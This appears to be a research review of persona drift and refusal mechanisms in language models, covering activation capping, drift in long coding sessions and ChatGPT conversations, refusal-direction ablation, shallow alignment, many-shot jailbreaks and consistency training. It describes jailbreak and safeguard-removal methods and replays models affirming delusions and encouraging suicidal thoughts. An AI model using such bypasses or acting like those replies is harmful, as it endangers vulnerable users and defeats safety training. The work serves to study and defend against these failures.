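Constant steering towards the assistant end could damage a model's abilities. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which intervenes only when the projection falls below a threshold. At each chosen layer, it replaces the activation h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h onto v, and τ is the threshold. If the projection is above τ, the minimum is zero and h doesn't change. If it is below τ, the formula adds just enough of v to raise the projection to τ and leaves the part of h perpendicular to v unchanged.

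Suppose τ is 5 and the projection is 2. The difference is −3, so the formula adds 3v and the new projection is 5. Ordinary steering with 3v would add 3 to every projection, as the table shows.

| Projection before | With capping at 5 | With constant steering of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 6 | 6 | 9 |

The operation sets a minimum. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), which adapts the technique to stop models from exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, calls the minimum a "floor" and uses "cap" only for a maximum.

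Capping a single layer was not enough to be useful. The researchers tried different groups of adjacent layers and four thresholds on Qwen and Llama, and got the best results from layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80. They set the threshold at the 25th percentile of the projections in 912,000 default and role-playing responses, which is roughly the assistant's average. Anthropic describes capping as a light intervention that leaves most behaviour unchanged, but with a floor so close to the average, it probably also adjusts many ordinary replies.

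With these settings, capping cut the rate of harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% (Anthropic's summary gives roughly 50%), but many attacks still worked. Without capping, the rates across the three models were 65.3% to 88.5%. A 60% cut would leave 26% to 35%, which is still many times the rate for the same questions without a persona.

The researchers checked for side effects with four tests covering instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. Capping did not lower the overall scores, and some settings slightly improved them. But the researchers had used these tests and the jailbreaks to choose the settings, so the results may be slightly too favorable. The tests also did not cover fiction or role-play, where users often want a model to leave its usual character and where capping seems most likely to interfere.

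Capping along the first principal component reduced harmful responses less than capping along the Assistant Axis, even though the two directions are similar and detect drift in the same kinds of conversation. A direction that works well for monitoring a model may therefore work less well for controlling it.

### Four conversations replayed

The jailbreak tests used short prompts. To see how capping works over a whole conversation, the researchers replayed four longer conversations that had gone wrong, with capping switched on and the user's messages unchanged.

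In the first conversation, the user told Qwen to play an information broker who arranges insider trading. Qwen's projection started far from the assistant end, and Qwen answered one unethical request after another. When the user asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby investor should do research, the projection gradually rose back into the normal range. In half of the repeated runs, Qwen then refused the next harmful request, which was for help with a fake passport.

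This is the paper's best evidence that a model can recover its character without intervention, but it also shows the limits of the measurement. Qwen's position on the axis looked normal, yet the model still failed to refuse half the time. Something from the earlier conversation was evidently affecting its answers without showing up on the axis. With capping, Qwen kept the broker's role but refused unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives.

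In the second conversation, which involved no jailbreak, a user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and that the two of them were making a great discovery. Qwen was cautious at first but began to agree under pressure. When the user mentioned that relatives were worried, it replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." The capped model discussed AI consciousness more carefully and encouraged healthier behaviour.

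The last two conversations were with isolated, distressed users. Qwen promised one of them permanent companionship, supported a plan to withdraw from other people, and missed a possible reference to suicide. With capping, it still offered sympathy but suggested contact with others. By the end of the other conversation, Llama was encouraging suicidal thoughts. With capping, it recognised that the user was in serious distress.

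None of these three conversations contained a request a model would normally refuse, yet keeping the model near its usual character helped, which supports the case for anchoring. But the evidence comes from a few chosen examples. The replays also could not show how a person would have reacted to the capped replies, because the researchers kept the user's messages the same. Lu and colleagues do not claim that these replies were the best way to support someone at risk.

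### An axis for each language

In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) rebuilt the axis for Qwen 3 32B from 30 roles and 50 questions. Their English version had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one, about as close as two runs of their procedure were to each other (0.969). A version built with the persona-vector method reached 0.831. The axis is therefore easy to reproduce and does not depend much on the exact list of roles, as long as they are a varied sample of the original ones.

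The direction changed in other languages. Yoo and colleagues translated the prompts into 30 languages and compared each axis with the English one. Similarity ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili, and was generally lower for languages with less text on the web. Noise explains only part of this, since the axes from two separate Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886. No native speakers checked the machine-translated prompts, so some of the difference could still come from the prompts.

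An English threshold does not work for these languages either. The model's ordinary state was above the published threshold in English and below it in all the others, so capping would alter its normal behaviour in every language but English. A projection is also not an absolute measure of character, since the reply to a Swahili speaker's first harmless question would look as if the model had already drifted.

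The same study supports the claim that a model's position on the assistant axis affects how often it gives harmful assistance. On a role-play jailbreak in nine languages, steering towards the assistant end reduced the rate of harmful assistance from 51.1% to 22.9%, and steering away raised it to 57.7%. Steering away along a language's own axis raised the rate by only 2.1 percentage points more than steering away along the English axis, so the axes evidently share much of their effect despite their different directions.

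### A floor under position but not under harm

Lu and colleagues describe post-training as a loose tether, which seems fair for the three models they studied. One system prompt was enough to replace the character, and a conversation about grief or consciousness had the same effect to a lesser degree. But all three are open models without reasoning training (the researchers switched off Qwen's thinking mode), and none was among the strongest even when the paper appeared. The finding may not apply to current models, particularly those whose developers have worked hard on character.

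Capping is close to the strongest kind of anchoring, because no conversation, however long, can push the projection at the capped layers below τ. If harmlessness depended entirely on this projection, capping should have stopped persona-based jailbreaks almost completely. A sizeable share still succeeded, so a model can evidently give harmful answers while its activations look like those of its usual assistant.

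One reason may be that refusal is largely separate from persona. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, measured the persona and refusal directions in two small models and found them almost at right angles, with cosine similarities of −0.118 in Llama and −0.060 in Qwen. Raising a model's position on the Assistant Axis therefore barely strengthens the refusal direction itself. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that steering models towards the assistant mostly produced harmless replies instead of refusals. Persona and refusal can still affect each other in later layers.

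None of these studies tested capping against many-shot jailbreaking, and it might work less well there. A persona-based jailbreak asks the model to become someone else, which shows up clearly on the axis. But a model that copies the courteous assistant in a many-shot prompt could stay near the assistant end, leaving capping nothing to correct. Bigelow and colleagues found that steering can offset the effect of examples, much as a change in the prior would, but they used vectors for specific traits such as psychopathy. Researchers could easily settle the question by recording the projection onto the axis as the number of examples grows.

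As in the many-shot experiments, no two models differed only in character training, so the study cannot show what keeps a model closer to its assistant persona. Comparing one model before and after character training would be more informative, but the researchers would probably need to rebuild the axis each time. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of open models with persona vectors, leaves open whether a map of one model's traits still holds after fine-tuning. If training changes the direction that represents the character, a projection onto the old axis could make the character look weaker when it is not.

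## Persona drift measured in behaviour over long sessions

Reading a model's activations requires access to its weights, which the developers of most widely used models do not release. But anyone can ask a model the same question at different points in a conversation and compare the answers. These tests show that a long transcript can change a model's manner considerably, often almost at once. They provide much less evidence on whether the model becomes more likely to do harm.

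### How a prompted persona fades

An early test studied personas assigned by a system prompt, not the character a model acquires in training. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, such as an instruction to reply in French or to always be joyful. For each round, they then replaced the user's message with a question that tested the instruction and had the model answer again. A short program scored the answer from 0 to 1, for example by estimating the probability that it was in French.

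In 200 conversations with another copy of itself, Llama 2 70B followed its instructions less and less as the rounds went on. It also began to follow the other copy's instructions, which it could only have picked up from that copy's messages.

Li and colleagues suspected that the drift came from the network's attention mechanism, which sets how much weight each earlier token gets when the model writes the next one. In one part of a smaller Llama model, the share of attention on the system prompt stayed roughly level within each reply and dropped sharply between turns. To counter this, they replaced the share π with π^k, where k is between 0 and 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. The model then followed its instructions better but was somewhat less accurate on a knowledge test. Repeating the system prompt before the user's messages also helped, and worked better late in the conversation.

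These results fit the attention explanation but do not prove it, since extra attention to an instruction would probably strengthen its effect no matter what had weakened it. The explanation is also harder to apply to a trained character, because newer text can draw attention away from a system prompt but not from the weights.

### Testing a session without disturbing it

*ContextEcho* tests an assistant's trained character during long coding sessions. It uses 57 sessions collected from 29 people's real work with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. The sessions ranged from 28 to 2,484 user turns, and between those turns the agents read files, ran commands and edited code.

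The researchers call their method snapshot-then-probe. They copy a session up to a chosen point, add one question to the copy, record the answer and throw the copy away. The original session never contains the question, so one test cannot influence the next. The 25 questions cover the model's identity, experiences, preferences, relationship with the user and work as a programmer. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scores the answers from 0 to 3. When the question asks for the model's favourite programming language, an answer that disclaims personal preferences gets a 3 and one that simply names a favourite gets a 0.

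A long prompt might change the answer just by being long. The researchers therefore ask the same question after meaningless placeholder text with the same number of characters and turns, and calculate

drift gap = (mean score after filler) − (mean score after the real session)

A positive gap means the session's content moved the model away from the usual assistant manner. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, scored 2.23 after filler and 1.40 after the real session, a gap of 0.83. On factual questions such as 7 times 8, the gap was zero for 21 of the 22 models tested, so the session had not simply made answers worse.

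In a single session of 1,242 user turns, 17 of 23 models from ten organisations had a gap of at least 0.30 on the five questions about programming. With all 25 questions, the gap was smaller for 22 of the 23 models. Questions such as "Who are you?" produced hardly any gap, so the models still identified themselves as usual while talking more freely about tastes and feelings.

### An early change

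The change usually came early, although the word "drift" suggests a slow process. Claude Sonnet 4.5 already had a gap of 0.68 after the agent's first step. Sonnet 4.6 had almost no gap after five steps but also reached 0.68 by step 25. Across all 57 sessions, the gap was present at the first checkpoint and shrank slightly afterwards.

When a session outgrows the context window, a coding tool compacts it by replacing older text with a summary. Compaction did not remove the gap. The researchers measured the gap before and after 169 compactions, and it changed by −0.03 on average, a size they had decided in advance to treat as negligible.

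The specific history of a session did not seem to matter either. Text from an unrelated session, or from the same session in shuffled order, had almost the same effect as the original, with differences below 0.02 points. Much of the effect may not depend on real content. For Claude Sonnet 5, the gap between the real session and an empty chat was 0.68, but the gap between the real session and meaningless placeholder text was only 0.20.

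The part of the gap that depends on content may be imitation. Claude Code sessions produced about twice the gap of Codex sessions in the same model, perhaps because the assistants in them write differently. Most of the 23 models were also reading a session that Claude had written, so someone else had written the assistant's turns, as in a many-shot prompt. If the models picked up Claude's manner from those turns, they were not treating them as another speaker's behaviour. The researchers have not tested all 23 models on sessions the models wrote themselves.

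### Judges and baselines

The size of the gap depends heavily on the judge. The main judge gave Sonnet 5 an average gap of about 0.17 across all 57 sessions. The averages from five judges ranged from −0.12 to +0.17, and their consensus was 0.04, about 1% of the scale. Differences between models were more consistent, with every judge finding larger gaps for Claude Haiku and GPT-5.5 than for Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. In September 2026, the researchers added newer models, which were not always steadier. The gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

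A small gap can also be misleading, as the results for four Claude models show. The last column covers requests for a single command with no explanation. It gives the typical length of a reply after the session as a multiple of its length after filler. The gaps come from unrounded scores.

| Model | After filler | After session | Gap | After session and reminder | Reply length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
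| Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 | 2.88 | 2.3× |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2.38 | 1.67 | 0.72 | 3.00 | 6.8× |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 1.47 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 3.00 | 7.5× |
| Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 | 2.77 | 7.9× |

The researchers treat the lack of a gap in Opus 4.1 as an important puzzle. A simple explanation is that Opus 4.1 scored only 0.88 after filler, so the session had little left to change. Llama 3.3 70B had no gap either, but it scored above 2.6 in both conditions. The gap alone therefore can't show whether a model kept the assistant's manner or hardly had it to begin with.

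Opus 4.1 did change in other ways. Its replies to the request for a bare command became about eight times longer, and over three sessions it followed the format 17.5 percentage points less often than after filler. Haiku had the largest gap in the table but the smallest increase in length. The drift gap is therefore not a general measure of how much a session changes a model. It also did not track the Assistant Axis in Qwen 3 32B, where steering the activations back towards the assistant end did not raise the score.

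### What the reminder restores

The researchers also tried to reverse the change by inserting a short exchange of about 78 tokens between the session and the question. The first user message reminds the model that it is an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences, no continuity between sessions and no opinions about the user. The second asks for a bare command and gives an example. With this reminder, nearly all the models scored close to 3. The effect did not decline over the next 20 turns in Sonnet 4.5, and it was still strong about 100 messages later in Sonnet 5.

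The researchers describe this as restoring the original persona, but the scores rose well above their starting point. Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.47 after filler and 3.00 with the reminder. The reminder describes almost exactly what the judge rewards, so a high score mainly shows that the model follows a recent instruction about how to describe itself.

Placebo exchanges help separate the effect of the reminder's content from the effect of any interruption. They had the same four-message structure as the reminder but dealt with unit conversions, note headings or numbered lists. Sonnet 5 averaged 1.54 with nothing inserted, 1.90 to 2.16 with a placebo and 2.91 with the reminder. An unrelated exchange therefore had some effect on manner, but the reminder's content added more.

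The unit-conversion placebo helped with output format about as much as the reminder did. Sonnet 5's pass rate on four strict formatting tasks that the reminder did not mention was 82.1% with nothing inserted, 90.2% with the reminder and 89.4% with the placebo.

A few dozen tokens can outweigh a session of thousands of steps, so developers can correct a model's manner without restarting and losing the session's useful content. In tests on three models, the next tool call matched the recorded one more closely with the session's own text in the prompt than with text from an unrelated task. But a manner that changes so easily in either direction is not stable. Recent text has a large effect here, as it does when many-shot prompts include sample refusals.

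### Manner and harm

None of the 25 questions calls for a harmful answer, and a model that starts saying it likes Python is no more dangerous than it was before. Some developers might want their model to talk about its preferences, and the scoring would then count part of its intended character as drift. A large gap would still show that the model describes itself inconsistently, but it would not show that the model's values have changed.

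Work on system prompts suggests that a model's manner might be connected to whether it produces harmful output. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models prompts describing personality traits such as agreeableness or neuroticism. Plain harmful requests never succeeded under any of these personalities, but jailbreak success rates changed with the personality even when the attack text stayed the same. One attack on Llama 2 7B succeeded 2% of the time with no personality prompt and 58% of the time when the model had a conscientious personality. A different attack on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 54% of the time with no personality prompt and as little as 2% of the time with one.

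A harmless change of manner can therefore weaken or strengthen a model's resistance to an attack, and it is hard to predict which from the trait alone. However, Park and colleagues changed the system prompt, not the length of the conversation, and they name multi-turn dialogue as a subject for further work. Snapshot-then-probe would suit such a study well, because researchers could add the same harmful request, with and without a jailbreak, to copies of a session taken at different points and count the harmful answers.

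### Models talking to each other

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) examines where conversations go without a human user, who would keep bringing in new material. Models debated 20 controversial topics with each other for 20 turns. Some debates paired a model with a copy of itself, and others paired two different models.

The researchers converted each reply into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, then subtracted the average for its topic so that the topic would not dominate the comparison. When copies of the same model debated each other, their replies started out similar across models, but over the turns each model's replies settled into a different region of this 384-dimensional space. For the selected models that were run repeatedly, runs of the same model ended in similar regions. The same pattern appeared when the copies were not assigned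 sides.

The numerical test of this separation is weaker than it looks. For each model, the test divides the mean squared distance between its final replies and those of the nearest other model by the spread of its own final replies, and any result above 1 counts as separation. But the distance between two sets of points includes both spreads, so two models with identical distributions of final replies would each score 2. Four of the eight models in the published results scored below 2.

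The repeated runs and the differences in style that a judge model found are better evidence. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.33 for commenting on the conversation itself, while Qwen 3.5 scored 0.12. Grok 4.1 argued back the most and agreed the least, and Nemotron agreed often and emphatically. The models also answered a questionnaire about their own position after every turn. When they had no assigned side, each settled at its own level of support and did not become steadily more extreme.

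When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 24% closer together than their final replies in debates with copies of themselves. Models paired with Claude Haiku also began to comment more on the conversation. Even so, the models mostly kept recognisable styles of their own.

A long conversation can strengthen a model's habits as well as weaken them, probably because more and more of the text in front of the model is its own. Whether this is desirable depends on the habits. Ko and Geiping recount an earlier finding by Anthropic that when copies of Claude Opus 4 talked to each other, in more than 90% of cases they moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to exchanges made up largely of symbols.

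### Long conversations with ChatGPT

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI published no failure rates with this statement and did not explain the mechanism.

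In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a system that switches to a different model when a conversation becomes sensitive. The switch is temporary and the system decides message by message, according to a statement by the head of ChatGPT that Willison (2025) reproduced. This could help if a model's behaviour depends mainly on the latest message, but the system has to recognise which messages are sensitive.

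A month later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported a test that came much closer to measuring how harm changes with conversation length. The company collected long conversations based on real situations where a model was especially likely to fail, including requests for self-harm instructions. Its latest models were over 95% reliable in the longer conversations, and the October version of GPT-5 was safer and held up better as conversations grew. This is encouraging evidence that training can reduce the decline. But the company designed the test itself, and the reliability figure doesn't show how reliability would change in still longer conversations.

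OpenAI made further changes in May 2026. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that the company trained ChatGPT to connect a later request with earlier warning signs and introduced short, temporary notes that carry serious safety concerns from one conversation to the next. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases involving suicide or self-harm and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. OpenAI gave no baselines, so these figures do not show how often the model still failed. If the 50% is a relative increase, it could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

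This work complicates the idea of a stable character, because a model whose concern for the user stays constant should still change its answers with context. A question about medication, for example, may be innocent at the start of a conversation and alarming after the user has expressed despair for an hour, and a safe model should answer it differently in the two cases.

Several US states have sued OpenAI over harms they attribute to ChatGPT, starting with Florida in June 2026. Florida's complaint cites a 16-year-old who died by suicide after extensive conversations with the chatbot, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The state's attorney general also described another user who died by suicide, alleging that ChatGPT kept engaging with him even though he often discussed suicide, according to The Capitolist's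 *Florida sues OpenAI* (2026). Some private suits allege that users' delusions grew with extended use, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns*.

Eight more states sued OpenAI in October. Their main charge is that it falsely presented its products as safe (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The complaints also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, failed to discourage suicide, and used flattery and imitated emotion to make users dependent. The states coordinated their suits, share lawyers and use long identical passages, so the complaints are not independent accounts of what happened.

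These are all unproven allegations. OpenAI has denied wrongdoing in earlier cases of this kind, and its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) urges people to reserve judgment while the courts establish the facts. Even if a court accepts that a conversation contributed to a death, that would not by itself show that the conversation's length weakened the safeguards, because the model might have given the same answer in a new chat. Investigators could test this by sending the user's final message to the same model with and without the earlier conversation and comparing the replies.

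## How learned refusals work and fail

OpenAI did not explain why ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations. Experiments on open models partly explain it for one safeguard, the learned refusal. In many of these models, refusing depends on a narrow feature of the activations and on the first few words of the reply, so an attack needs to change little to prevent a refusal. Newer training methods make refusals much harder to bypass, but the published tests provide little evidence about long prompts.

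### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They found a refusal direction in each model in the same way as a persona vector, by subtracting one average from another:

r = (mean activation, harmful instructions) − (mean activation, harmless instructions)

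To remove this direction, they scaled r to length 1, which gives r̂, and replaced each activation h with

h − ⟨r̂, h⟩ · r̂

This sets the component of h along r̂ to zero and leaves the rest of h unchanged. Editing the weights so that no layer can write along r̂ makes the removal permanent.

Removing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, so the direction helps cause refusals. The system prompt still mattered. On HarmBench, Llama 2 7B with the direction removed gave harmful answers about 80% of the time with no system prompt, but only about 23% of the time with Meta's default one, which stresses safety.

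In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) made the same kind of edit to two newer models. Compliance with harmful requests rose from 23% to 78% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 24% to 69% in Qwen 2.5 7B. The edit hardly changed scores on school mathematics, but it lowered Qwen's accuracy on a test of recognising toxic language from 83% to 68%.

Arditi and colleagues also noted that the models' chat personality seemed unchanged apart from refusal. This bears on anchoring, because if the assistant character had ruled out harm by itself, the models should have declined in other ways once the standard refusal was gone. They mostly did not. But nobody had built these characters to have strong values, and researchers have since removed the refusal direction from models that learned a persona during pretraining.

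### More than one direction

Later work has revised the idea that a single direction controls refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reviews two of these revisions. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions in which each direction can control refusal. A cone contains every mixture of a few basic directions in positive amounts. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, with a harmfulness signal at the end of the user's instruction and a refusal signal at the tokens just after it. Some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal intact, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

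Kabir and Tiganj saw a similar split in behaviour. They used reinforcement learning to train models to comply with harmful requests, then asked them whether those requests broke safety policies. The models' judgements were close to those they had made before this training.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, including refusing for safety reasons, because a task was beyond the model's abilities, or because a request was too vague. Each category had its own direction, and the safety-related directions resembled each other most. Yet steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The researchers explain this by proposing that all refusals share a core set of features, while other features shape how the model words each kind.

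One direction is often enough to switch refusal off, but it is not the whole mechanism. Its meaning also depends on how researchers find it. The original method compared harmful with harmless instructions, which could mix the recognition of harm with the decision to refuse. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) also uses the difference of means, but compares prompts that a model refused with prompts that it answered.

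### Only a few tokens deep

A refusal can also be narrow in time. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

P(answer) = P(first token) · P(rest of the answer | first token)

Suppose the first factor is 0.5 and the second is 0.9, so the probability of the answer is 45%. Training that cuts only the first factor, to 0.001, lowers this to 0.09%, and the model looks safe. But if something else supplies the first token, the model still completes the answer 90% of the time.

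The safety-trained Llama 2 7B began 96.1% of its replies to a set of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi and colleagues then started the replies of the base model, which had no safety training, with similar refusals. Its rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording. Most of the apparent safety can therefore come from pretraining, because the base model usually continues a refusal once its reply starts with one.

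They then compared the trained and base models' predictions at each token of prepared harmful answers. The predictions differed much more over the first few tokens than later on. Some of this decline might occur after any training, because later words are easier to predict from what comes before. More convincing evidence comes from a direct test, in which the trained model often continued a harmful answer after the researchers supplied its first few tokens.

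The researchers suggest two reasons for this. People who write training examples would not normally start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the later part of a harmful answer, so training has little chance to penalise it.

To fix this, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the missing examples. They used 256 harmful requests paired with refusals, and half the time the refusal came after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They mixed in ordinary instructions to preserve the model's usual behaviour. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies when the researchers supplied the start of the answer.

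| Harmful tokens supplied | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 51.5 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 56.1 | 3.4 |
| 40 | 57.0 | 4.5 |

The model lost little general quality, with its win rate against an older model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%. Protection against other attacks was less complete. On two benchmarks, an attack that adds an optimised string of text to the request still succeeded 18% to 19% of the time, down from 37% and 66%.

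In another of their experiments, fine-tuning the model to describe itself as absolutely obedient raised its rate of harmful replies from zero to 79.5%. When they repeated the fine-tuning with a strong penalty on changes to the first five tokens, the rate reached only 8.1%. The fine-tuning also taught the model to open with agreement, so the experiment cannot show whether the new identity itself worked mainly through the opening words.

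Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, also found safety changes concentrated in early token positions. However, how deep the changes go depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed unsafe tokens. At positions 20 to 100, training in stages scored 9.0 on average, compared with 3.3 for standard direct preference optimisation.

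A model may detect internally that its answer is harmful and still continue it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that this internal signal grows clearer as the answer gets longer. The signal is faint at the words of the answer itself, but strong if researchers insert the tokens that normally mark the start of an assistant's turn.

Many-shot jailbreaking may exploit the same weakness. Hundreds of example answers that open by complying make the model more likely to open its real reply the same way, even though the attacker does not write that opening. Once the model has started to comply, a shallow refusal does little to stop the rest of the reply. This is an inference, because Qi and colleagues did not test many-shot prompts.

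### How harmful examples move a question

Chen and colleagues studied how many-shot prompts change a model's internal activations. They recorded the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B at the last token of a harmful question that followed 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful examples. They then plotted these activations on a two-dimensional map fitted to separate harmful prompts from benign ones when presented on their own. With one example, the activations were in the harmful region, where the model normally refuses. They moved steadily away from it as examples were added, and with 16 they were entirely on the benign side.

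This is good evidence of a cumulative effect, but crossing the map's boundary does not determine what the model does. With 32 examples, the attack on Qwen succeeded only 22% of the time. Chen and colleagues also did not report a control with harmless examples, so part of the movement may come from any long dialogue before the question. Because the map does not separate recognizing harm from refusing, it can't show which of the two the examples weaken.

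The paper's defence, SafeEnd, places a single sample refusal after the final question. In tests with 32 to 256 harmful examples, it kept attack success at or below about 4% in Llama and Qwen and about 2.5% in Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Llama's undefended rate was 63.5%, which the paper's main results label as a 32-shot figure but which appears elsewhere in the paper as the peak, at 64 shots. A rival defence that retrained Llama left the attack success rate at 25% and made the model refuse 28% of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions, up from 9%.

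SafeEnd also cut the success rate of two kinds of multi-turn attack to 0% in all four models of the main comparison. One of these attacks had succeeded every time against GPT-4o. However, the attackers did not adapt to the defence, and the researchers call for tests against attackers who do.

### Does the effect resemble fine-tuning?

Chen and colleagues argue that a many-shot prompt acts like temporary fine-tuning on the harmful examples. They start from an algebraic result that a context changes one layer's output in the same way as a small change to the layer's weights would. This is true of any context, including a recipe, so it does not show that harmful examples in a prompt act like harmful training.

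The second step is meant to show that. Let Z(x; θ) be the activation for question x in a network with weights θ. The researchers write the activation after N examples as

Z\*(x; θ) = Z(x; θ − (η/N) · Σ ∇Lᵢ)

Lᵢ is the training loss on the ith harmful answer, ∇Lᵢ is its gradient, and η is a step size. The right side is the activation after one step of fine-tuning on the examples. The paper defines Z\* this way and then derives the direction of the shift, so it assumes the similarity to fine-tuning rather than proving it.

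The formula also fits the paper's results poorly. Dividing by N turns the sum into an average, so unless η grows with N, 16 similar examples should move the question about as far as one does, but the measured movement kept growing with more examples. A sum also does not depend on order, yet the sample refusal worked far better at the end of the prompt than at the start.

The defence clearly changes behaviour, but probably not in the way Chen and colleagues describe. They describe the sample refusal as pulling the question's representation back, but models of this kind read from left to right, so text after the question cannot change the activations at the question itself. It can only change later activations, including those at the point where the reply begins.

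Outside evidence indirectly supports this. Kabir and Tiganj found that restoring the refusal direction largely repaired models that had lost it through editing, but did not repair models fine-tuned on harmful answers. A many-shot prompt looks more like the editing, because one short refusal can largely cancel its effect. But their fine-tuning was much heavier than anything a prompt could imitate, and it caused broad damage that lighter training might not. Researchers could settle this by lightly fine-tuning a copy of a model on the examples in the prompt and checking whether its activations shift in the same direction as they do under the prompt.

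### Consistency training

A model that already refuses a request on its own only needs to keep refusing it when other text surrounds it. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) train models to do this in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They pair each clean prompt, such as a harmful request on its own, with a wrapped version that adds jailbreak text. They then fine-tune the model to give its answer to the clean prompt when it sees the wrapped one. Because the model generates the target answers, nobody has to write them.

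A second version works on activations instead of words. It penalises the squared distance between the model's activations on the two prompts:

loss = average of ‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖²

Here h₀ comes from the model before training, and the average covers all layers but only the final tokens that both prompts share.

The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking mode off. The first two columns give the percentage of jailbreak attempts that succeeded on two test sets. The last two give the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered.

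| Training | ClearHarm | WildguardTest | XSTest | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 47.2 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| Consistent words | 2.9 | 8.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 |
| Consistent activations | 52.2 | 24.0 | 81.4 | 95.2 |
| An older model's replies | 11.2 | 13.9 | 82.6 | 87.5 |

Training on words made the model far more robust but also caused many more needless refusals. The researchers expect that mixing in examples of harmless requests would reduce these refusals. In the last row, ordinary fine-tuning on replies from an older model gave most of the same protection with fewer needless refusals. Much of the benefit may therefore come from training on jailbreaks, and less from training the model to agree with itself.

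The two versions also worked differently inside the network. In an experiment on sycophancy, training on words made a small Gemma model more consistent, but its activations on the two prompts moved further apart. A model can evidently learn to give the right answer without its representation returning to where it was. This is another reason to doubt that the drift Chen and colleagues measured fully explains a jailbreak.

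### Learning from its own mistakes

Fixed training answers have a weakness, according to Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*: the model may memorise their surface form. In the new method, the model being trained (the student) writes a fresh reply to the wrapped prompt at every step. A frozen copy of the original (the teacher) reads the clean prompt and scores the student's reply token by token:

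δₜ = log P_student(token | wrapped prompt, reply so far) − log P_teacher(token | clean prompt, reply so far)

If the student gives "Sure" a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 0.1%, δ is log 500, or about 6.2, and training pushes the student strongly away from that word.

On 100 held-out harmful requests with fixed jailbreak wording, the new method cut the attack success rate in three open models from 32–38% to at most 1%, and the older method cut it to at most 4%. The researchers then trained a separate attacker against each defended model. In Qwen3-4B, these attackers succeeded on 12% of the requests with the older method and none with the new one. In Qwen3-8B, they succeeded on 4% with the older method and 1% with the new one.

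The overall gap in defence rate is harder to determine because the abstract gives the older method's average as 87%, while the results section implies about 95%. The methods differ more clearly in their side effects. The older one reduced GPT-OSS-20B to single-digit scores on tests of science, mathematics and instruction following, while the new one preserved much more of the model's ability.

The new method could still leave refusals shallow. The teacher's predictions depend on the student's reply so far, so if that reply has already begun to comply, a teacher with a shallow refusal will also predict continued compliance. Training would then mainly correct the opening words. Irpan and colleagues suggest combining consistency training with the halfway refusals that Qi and colleagues used, which would address this problem.

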